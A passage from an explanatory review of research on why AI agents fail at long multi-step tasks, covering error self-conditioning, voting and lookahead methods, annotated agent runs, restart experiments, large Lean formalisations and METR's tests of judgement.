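The error rate therefore rose as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain the rise. Larger models also lasted many more turns than smaller ones that had done just as well on the first turn.

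### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall because the record of the run gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length accounts for part of the drop. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the further accuracy fell.

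Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was correct, but they got worse as the share of wrong answers in that record grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes may include another mistake.

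Other controlled tests support this. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar experiment with long answers, in which earlier errors and length each lowered later accuracy. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six small models tested became more likely to make exactly the same tool call again after it failed. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, though they had never written it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the record, regardless of the error message's wording.

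An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a series of 400 records while doing other small tasks on each. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. In separate runs, Serval raised one of the model's numbers to 10 above the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number, so the count stayed wrong. When Serval put the true count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

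A rising error rate makes long tasks much harder than a constant one would. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate after *d* steps as a straight line:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L}$$

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, and γ/*L* is the amount it rises with each step. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step. The model then completes 55% of 100-step tasks but only 11% of 200-step tasks. If the second 100 steps were as reliable as the first, it would complete 30% of the 200-step tasks. The hazard also rose during the run in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

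### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. It may also be because these models are trained partly with rewards for correct results, and so depend less on continuing a text in the most likely way.

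Deleting older turns from the record also helped models without reasoning. Asking models to recheck their totals was less reliable. It helped some models early on but filled the space they had for text, and other models made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Reasoning may not give the same protection on other tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each problem with and without a wrong earlier answer in the conversation. If the wrong answer had no effect, a model should find the same problems easy in both conditions. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Each result came from 50 attempts, so chance probably explains some of the gap between these correlations and 1.

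Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose values each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the risk of error was the same for every number, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 additions.

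These results favour the step-counting view, because every step was easy and the models differed in how many they could do in a row. But a model can add numbers in any order, so it doesn't have to work through them one at a time. The team therefore also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again the models could do much longer chains with reasoning.

### A million moves without an error

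The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

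In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, and gave each move to a separate call. Each call received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so no long record of mistakes could influence it.

The team also used voting. They asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If a single vote is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the chance of choosing the correct move is

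$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

where *k* is the required lead (not the Weibull shape parameter). With one wrong vote in a thousand, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves then rises from practically zero to 99.9%. With one wrong vote in a hundred, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance, but a lead of four would give 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains affordable on very long tasks.

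This calculation works only if the errors are close to random, and for GPT-4.1-mini they mostly were. Meyerson and colleagues collected two answers to each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and the model never got both answers to the same move wrong. Its error rate also didn't rise noticeably as they added disks. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to decide.

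Voting helped much less in the running-total task, improving Gemma3-12B's results only slightly. One likely reason is that all the votes were based on the same record, including any mistakes in it. Separate calls may therefore have contributed to the million-move result both by keeping old errors out of the model's input and by making new errors less alike.

### A shorter puzzle with harder steps

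In *LEAD*, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé tested the same approach on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It starts with a row of *n* red pieces, an empty cell and *n* blue pieces, and the two colours have to swap sides. A piece can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces on each side. As in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the model was given the strategy and the current position in each call, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

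Pushkin and Abbé tested OpenAI's o4-mini 25 times on each move of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, which takes 4,095 moves. It got no move wrong more than twice, an error rate of at most 8%. On Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini made almost no errors on most of the 195 moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 pieces on each side.

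The model usually chose the right move at these hard steps, which required no clever idea, but then wrote down the new position incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one red piece from a long row of identical red pieces, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Every disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy, and o4-mini's errors there came mostly from choosing the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but haven't tested it.

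### Why voting entrenches consistent errors

Voting selects the answer that a model gives most often, so it helps only where that answer is correct. For example, one model might have a 1% error rate on every move of a 195-move puzzle. Another might always be right on 193 of the moves but give one particular wrong answer 60% of the time on each of the other two. Without voting, the first model would complete the puzzle 14% of the time and the second 16%.

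If each model votes until one answer leads by three, the first completes the puzzle 99.98% of the time. The second usually gives the same wrong answer on a hard move, so voting lowers its chance of getting each hard move right from 40% to 23%, and its chance of completing the puzzle falls to 5%. Requiring a lead of ten would reduce its chance of completing the puzzle to 0.03%.

By contrast, even if o4-mini had an 8% error rate on all 4,095 Tower of Hanoi moves, it would solve the puzzle about 98% of the time if it voted on each move until one answer led by five votes. The attempt fails if a wrong answer wins the vote at any step. If the wrong votes at a step are scattered among many answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes.

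Voting also helps less when errors share a cause, even if they aren't identical. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) includes a proof that adding voters reduces a majority's error rate to zero if their errors are independent, but only to a fixed minimum above zero if the errors are correlated.

### How looking ahead helps

When each move goes to a separate model call, each call starts from the position the previous one reported. If a piece is missing from that position, later calls can't put it back because they have no earlier position to compare with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their method, also called LEAD, gives the model a little more context at difficult moves.

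The model first generates the next move several times, and the method accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model works out eight moves in a row, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. The method discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the next move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

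Starting earlier can make a hard step easy. With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. It also tended to stay on track through all eight moves if it got the first one right. A record of correct steps seems to make a model more likely to get later steps right, just as a record of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

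The table compares success rates for separate calls alone, separate calls with voting, and LEAD. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Model | Pieces on each side | Moves | Separate calls | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
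| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one. If every step carried the same small risk of error, the longer puzzle would have been harder. The results make sense if some puzzle sizes happen to contain a position that GPT-5.2 consistently copies wrongly.

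LEAD accepts a move without looking ahead whenever the first answers all agree, so it can accept a wrong move. For the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, the first answers agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens than voting. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting.

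With the full method, o4-mini's success rate at that size was 76%. When Pushkin and Abbé removed parts of the method, the rate fell to 28% without the extra moves ahead and to zero when the votes no longer came from different starting positions. So most of the benefit came from approaching the same step in more than one way.

### Different models stumble at different steps

Pushkin and Abbé also compared where each model's errors fell in the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side. They used total variation distance, which is 0 if two models spread their errors over the steps in the same proportions and 1 if they never fail at the same step. The distance was much larger between different models than between two samples from the same model, so the hard steps mostly differed from model to model. Switching models at a difficult step might help, though the paper doesn't test this.

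Errors concentrated at a few steps support the hardest-subtask view. They fit the threshold model less well, because GPT-5.2 could do its hardest step perfectly when it started two moves earlier. Its failure was a copying error much like those the step-counting view describes, except that it kept happening in the same place.

Both kinds of error can occur in a single task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before. When one company hosted the model, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

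In one version, one copy of the model kept track of the calculation and a second copy did the arithmetic. The second copy's errors were random, and taking the majority of three answers removed almost all of them. The first copy, however, skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, 40 to 47, in seven runs, all of which failed. More votes on the arithmetic could not have helped, because the first copy never sent those rounds to the second.

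Models make both scattered slips and repeated errors at particular steps, and which kind appears depends on the task and the model. The puzzles can't show which is more common in professional work. An agent speeding up a program, for example, has to decide what the steps are, and it can run tests that reveal some of its mistakes. GPT-5.2, the newest model in these puzzle tests, also predates current models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may fail repeatedly at fewer steps or at different ones.

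Tools would also change the results. Pushkin and Abbé cite a finding that models which fail to write out a puzzle's full solution can still write a short program that produces it. An agent with a computer could run that program without having to copy a row of checkers.

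## Where recorded agent runs go wrong

In the puzzle experiments, researchers knew every step in advance, but in professional tasks the agent chooses its own steps, so researchers have to work from records of what it did. They can read a failed run and mark where it went wrong, or restart the agent partway through and see whether it fails again.

### Marking the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Salman Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs: 565 in software engineering, 1,851 in computer use (here, typing commands in a terminal) and 102 in science, where agents analysed biological data. Runs averaged about 30 steps in the first two fields and 10 in science. Most came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers released many of the runs as a dataset called TRAVERSE.

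Annotators called a step a mistake if it was a decision (not just a look at a file), was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the first two scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake.

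An AI model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs into 78 types and judged whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. A second model often disagreed with the first about a mistake's type but agreed fairly well about its broad family, so the results for families are more reliable than those for types.

Bad actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning faults made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. For example, an agent might misdiagnose a bug and then issue several commands that fail as a result. Counting wrong steps therefore overstates how many separate errors an agent makes.

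Runs tend to go wrong at diagnosis and choice of strategy, which sound like hard steps, so a defender of the hardest-subtask view can cite this pattern as support. But the labels record only what kind of step failed, not how often the agent would fail there. An agent that diagnoses most bugs correctly can still jump to a conclusion now and then.

### How often agents recover

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. They solved 72% of such runs in software engineering and 19% in computer use. If first mistakes were equally common in both, the effective hazard would be about three times as high in computer use as in software engineering.

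Rahman and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages often led them to a working fix anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Within each field, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. The software results are consistent with small errors that good checks can catch, while the computer-use results look more like failures at hard steps.

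Newer models also struggle to repair errors that produce no warning. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) took 129 errors that agents had made in customer service and other tool-using tasks, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. They restored each task to the point just after the error and let 12 models continue from there. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fixed the error and finished the task in 16% of its runs.

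Overall, the models corrected the error without help in 2% of runs. Telling them which action had been wrong left this figure at 2%, while giving them a repair plan raised it to 11%. So for many models, working out the repair was a hard step, as well as finding the error.

These recovery rates are not directly comparable with the 30.5%. Dokme and colleagues chose errors that still left something to repair, and 15 of the 129 were provably impossible to fix. They also required the agent to undo the damage, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted any run that solved the task. This difference matters because, in one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed had left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments.

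Some errors are fatal at once, as the simplest step-counting model assumes. Dokme and colleagues checked 30 runs state by state and could identify, for nine errors, exactly when repair became impossible. All nine became impossible to repair as soon as the agent took the wrong action. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended.

### Wrong steps come in clusters

In TRAVERSE's software engineering runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The figures for computer use were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one in software engineering, and 11 times as likely in computer use.

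When errors cluster, more runs are free of mistakes. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong overall. At that rate, about 40% of 30-step runs would contain no mistakes with the clustering, compared with 23% if errors were independent.

Some errors cause the next, since agents build on their own wrong results, but differences between runs could also make errors more common after other errors. Suppose an agent gets half of its steps wrong in a tenth of its runs and 1% wrong in the others, and that no step affects the next. A step is then wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct one and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, because a wrong step usually means the run is one of the bad ones.

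Both explanations contradict the simplest step-counting model, in which every step has the same chance of failure. If errors cause further errors, a more general version of the model still fits, because the chance of failure can vary from step to step. If some runs are bad from the start, the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of steps.

### Failures with no marked mistake

The annotators found no first mistake in 588 of the failed runs, or 43%. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science.

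A failure that builds up gradually contradicts the simplest hardest-subtask model, in which the agent does well until it reaches a step it can't do, and it doesn't fit a single fatal slip either. But the labelling rule can miss hard steps. An agent speeding up the trading tool might try one sensible approach after another and never think of how to split the calculation. None of its decisions would be wrong given what it knew, so an annotator would have nothing to mark. Nobody has measured how many of the 588 runs failed this way.

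### Restarting failed runs

When annotators do find a single mistake, the agent may have failed at a hard step or had bad luck at an ordinary one. Restarting the agent many times from just before the mistake can help tell these apart, since the agent will usually get past an ordinary step.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran this kind of test on coding agents. They restored the files and the agent's record as they stood after a given step, let the agent continue several times, and counted how often its final code passed the tests. If *V*ₜ is the chance of success after step *t* of a failed run with *T* steps, then

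$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_{t-1}-V_t)=V_0-V_T=p$$

where *p* is the agent's pass rate on the task, since its chance of success is *p* at the start and zero at the end. Each drop in *V* therefore shows how much of the original chance the agent lost there.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and the team restarted 47 of its failed runs about 330 times each. They called a failure a "cliff" if one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions for this agent, and 20 cliffs and 40 erosions for a smaller model.

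A cliff, where the chance of success drops sharply at one step, is consistent with both views. It can occur when one unlucky slip ruins a run or when the agent fails a hard step that it only sometimes passes. In one case, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after. Since it usually failed even when it restarted before the search, this doesn't look like plain bad luck, though some of those failures may have come from later steps.

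The erosions fit neither simple model, but most of them were uneven. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the loss, far more than if the loss had been spread equally over dozens of steps. Many failures therefore had a few bad moments rather than a single decisive one. The exact positions of the drops are uncertain, because when Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the correct step only 28% of the time.

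These restarts also leave out the tasks where the hardest-subtask view is strongest. Shen and colleagues chose failures from 21 tasks that the agent had passed in two to six of eight attempts. The agent had failed all eight attempts at another 28 of the 150 tasks, which account for nearly three-fifths of its failures. Its chance of success on those tasks was close to zero from the first step, so restarting could not show where that chance dropped.

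### Labelled mistakes and measured drops

Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to find the first mistake in each run, using TRAVERSE's definition. At about two-thirds of the steps these models chose, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still didn't drop at five of the ten steps tested. A step that looks like the first mistake may therefore not have made the agent less likely to succeed.

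One reason may be that TRAVERSE's definition excludes simply reading a file, and 81% of the steps with the largest drops were reads. The agent would read something, draw the wrong conclusion and write the faulty code later. The largest drop came about 28% of the way through the median run, usually before the agent had changed any code. TRAVERSE's labels are good evidence of what visibly went wrong but weaker evidence of which step decided the outcome.

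A failed run may also have no single deciding step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so testing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah averages each step's effect over the possible combinations of steps, which splits the blame about equally. So far, Shah has checked this method only on artificial examples with known causes.

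### Replacing a single action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether replacing a single action can rescue a failed run. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that small models repeated when they tried again. Another AI model read each failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent then continued alone five separate times from that point.

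Agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help, so Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's own action at the same step and subtracted the success rate of those replays from the success rate with a correction. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised success by 51 percentage points. Using whichever model's correction worked best for each failure would have given a success rate of 72%. For five of the failures, no model's correction worked.

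So one action was enough to rescue many runs that the agent would otherwise almost always fail. This is some of the best evidence for the hardest-subtask view, but the study's design favours that view. Canale and Soulis built the tasks around traps in which one overlooked fact changes the correct action, and they excluded runs that used up their step limit.

The steps where agents failed were often easy ones that they left out. In 17 of 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent never opened an attachment. These failures were easier to repair than the other 16, because the replacement action only had to make the agent look at the attachment.

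Canale and Soulis also looked for repeatable failures in a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, on the late-delivery tasks. It passed 92% of them at the first attempt. Only three of its failures recurred often enough to qualify, and the agent succeeded 60 to 80% of the time when the researchers replayed those runs without any correction. Its few failures were therefore mostly slips, whereas the weaker model had failed at these tasks repeatedly. Whether small errors or hard steps better explain the failures on a set of tasks can thus change as agents improve.

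### Lengthening tasks step by step

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON that turns short tasks into longer ones. For operating-system and database tasks, they inserted extra steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as checking permissions. For web and robot-arm tasks, they combined several short tasks into one. All the original tasks were solvable, and GPT-5-mini had already passed the ones used in the web and operating-system tests. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both 2025 models.

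Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply in every domain. On the web it collapsed after very few additions, while agents kept moderate success for longer on operating-system and database tasks. The robot-arm results fell fastest:

| | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

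If the risk per step were constant, the second-level tasks would have to be nearly 12 times as long as the shortest ones for the GPT-5 models' success rate to fall from 93% to 41%. That is unlikely for tasks with three cubes. The strict threshold model doesn't explain the drop any better, because under that model an agent that can do each part can do the whole.

Combining tasks can create new ways to fail. In one recorded run, the agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that was still holding the first. This mistake can't happen in a task with one cube. The model also had to write the whole plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't see the problem and change the plan.

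Wang and colleagues used an AI model to sort the failures into seven causes: changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, poor planning, accumulated errors, forgotten constraints and limited memory. Planning errors were especially common, and the paper reports that planning and memory problems dominated as tasks grew longer. An agent might apply a "new items only" filter, then add a refurbished product to the basket many pages later. The categories overlap, and two human experts agreed only moderately well when they sorted 40 of the failures.

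*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, includes a result that helps separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks, but less than 10% when researchers placed the same tasks in a longer history of interactions. The information the agents needed was still in that history, but they lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive actions.

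## Very long tasks that can be checked, and tasks that need judgement

Longer tasks are usually harder, but two kinds of work help separate length from difficulty. One is very long projects in which a computer can check every part, and the other is short tasks that depend on judgement no computer can check.

### Two enormous proofs

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Lean is one such language, and it rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before.

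In October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents started from a blueprint and that the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

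*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations, mostly definitions and theorems. Without any checking, agents would have to average no more than about one fatal error per three million declarations to have an even chance of getting them all right.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents worked largely on their own for about eleven days and produced tens of thousands of intermediate theorems (Direct Message News, *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem*, 2026). People had expected formalising the original 129-page proof to take years (Udinmwen, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026).

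The classification has over a hundred times as many pages as the proof of Fermat's theorem, but its Lean version is only about three times as long. The proof of Fermat's theorem relies on a great deal of other mathematics, while the classification is more elementary. Before the classification was formalised, a commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, thought it was hopelessly long for people to formalise. But the commenter thought AI might soon make a decent job of it because the arguments were "far more low level".

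The half-life model would not have predicted these results. If the risk of failure per hour stays constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a week's work would complete a year's work (50 working weeks) about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But this assumes a single run in which nothing catches the agent's errors.

### How a check removes the cost of length

Suppose a project has *n* parts, and an agent gets part *i* right with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt. Without a check, the chance of getting every part right is the product of these probabilities. If a reliable check tests each part and the agent can retry until it passes, the project eventually succeeds as long as no *p*ᵢ is zero. The expected number of attempts is

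$$\mathbb{E}[\text{attempts}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Suppose agents got each of Axiom's 380 smaller tasks right 90% of the time. Without checks, they would complete all of them correctly about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ tries. If each task were checked and retried until it passed, they would need about 422 attempts in total. A project twice as long would need twice as many attempts, and so more computing power, but it would be no less likely to succeed.

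Hard steps still matter. If the agents got one of the 380 tasks right only once in a thousand tries, that task would need about 1,000 attempts, more than twice as many as all the others combined. If they could never do it, the project would fail. At a hard step, a check helps more than voting because it can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

The classification contained at least one step that retries could not fix. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof of this theorem was false, so further attempts to prove that claim could not have succeeded. A new theorem closed the gap, building on a theory that the group theorist Ronald Solomon published in 1976. Solomon and another expert, Richard Lyons, helped, so the project doesn't show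 that agents could have got past the problem alone.

Length also matters again if the check sometimes accepts wrong work. If it accepts a share *f* of wrong attempts and all correct ones, an accepted part is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The table shows the chance that all 380 parts are correct when the agent gets each one right on 90% of attempts.

| Share of wrong attempts the check accepts | Chance that all 380 parts are correct |
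|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | Practically zero |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0% | 100% |

Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, though people still have to check that the definitions and final statement mean what they should. Ordinary software tests miss more errors, so small ones can accumulate in a large program that passes all its tests.

### Large software projects

MirrorCode is a set of software tasks in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent has an unusually good way to check its work, because it can compare its version's output with the original's.

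Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2026 that agents can often do massive software tasks, including ones that would take a person months, if the results are easy to verify. The program Greenblatt used to run the agents mostly split the work into smaller pieces. Agents are good at taking over a half-finished project if earlier agents have written down clearly where things stand.

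In an online exchange about this argument, a critic proposed measuring the length of such tasks differently. If an unlimited supply of people could work on the project, but each had to leave after a fixed time, the task's length would be the shortest stint that still let them finish it. By this measure, the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year.

Greenblatt thought this was reasonably likely, and suggested capping the total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally require. But Greenblatt argued that a one-week horizon would mean more on this measure than on the usual one. An agent that could match a team of people who each worked for a week might speed up AI research a lot.

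The theorems in a large proof depend on each other, as METR's definition of a long task requires, but once the team has settled exactly what a theorem states, one agent can prove it while another uses it. But in debugging, nobody knows what the later parts will be until the earlier ones are done. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that agents can complete long tasks when the work divides into parts that a computer can check, but weaker evidence about long tasks that don't divide this way.

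### METR's tests of judgement

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested AI models on work that a program can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar therefore seems to be lower than what METR needs for its research. It is unclear how many designs by people would have been good enough.

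Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. The test was probably similar to Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset METR (2026) used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against positions in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each argument for strength, correctness and other qualities, and gave it an overall rating. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Experts don't fully agree with each other, so the best achievable correlation is about 0.85.

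Rating an argument probably takes an expert minutes, since the dataset contains 2,140 expert ratings, and at an hour each they would have taken more than a year of full-time work. Designing an evaluation takes longer, perhaps days. These are rough guesses, but both tasks are probably shorter than the week-long software tasks that the best models can now complete about half the time.

METR (2026) found a similar contrast within a single model, Claude Mythos 5, which it tested in June. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. It also sometimes misinterpreted subtle instructions in the software tasks.

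Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did better on work that can be checked. METR (2026) considered it substantially better at such tasks than another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, mainly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. But METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

Agents can also lack much more ordinary skills. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, at a time when leading models could do software tasks that took people hours.

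### Missing skills or missing feedback

These results favour the view that agents fail at long tasks because of the hardest subtasks. If length were the main obstacle, a model that can do a week of programming should have little trouble with a task that takes a person ten minutes.

A defender of the step-counting view can reply that the short tasks lack feedback. Suppose designing an evaluation involves 20 small decisions, and an agent has a 5% chance of getting each one badly wrong. If nothing reveals these errors, it produces a sound design 36% of the time. If tests caught 90% of the errors and the agent fixed them, it would succeed 90% of the time. An agent could therefore seem to lack judgement when it is making the same small errors that tests catch in its code.

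This reply is plausible for evaluation design, where one bad early choice can spoil the rest. It is less convincing for rating a single argument, which involves far fewer decisions. Researchers could test it by having a model rate each argument many times and averaging the ratings. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so the average should agree with the experts much better than a single rating does. If it doesn't, the model is consistently misjudging the arguments.

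Feedback also doesn't always help an agent that lacks a skill. In the SecondChance experiments, telling models which of their actions were wrong did not make them better at repairing the damage.

Training may also connect the two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models may therefore lack judgement because they got little feedback on such tasks during training. If so, adding a check while they work would not immediately give them it.

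Evidence from AI companies' own work is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated 80% horizons of about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

Missing judgement might explain part of this gap, but so might the way people measured task length. METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take, and on some routine fixes they took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. If the companies' figures are based on employees who know the code well, adjusting for this difference could reduce the gap to a factor of about two to eight.

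### Testing the same task with and without a check

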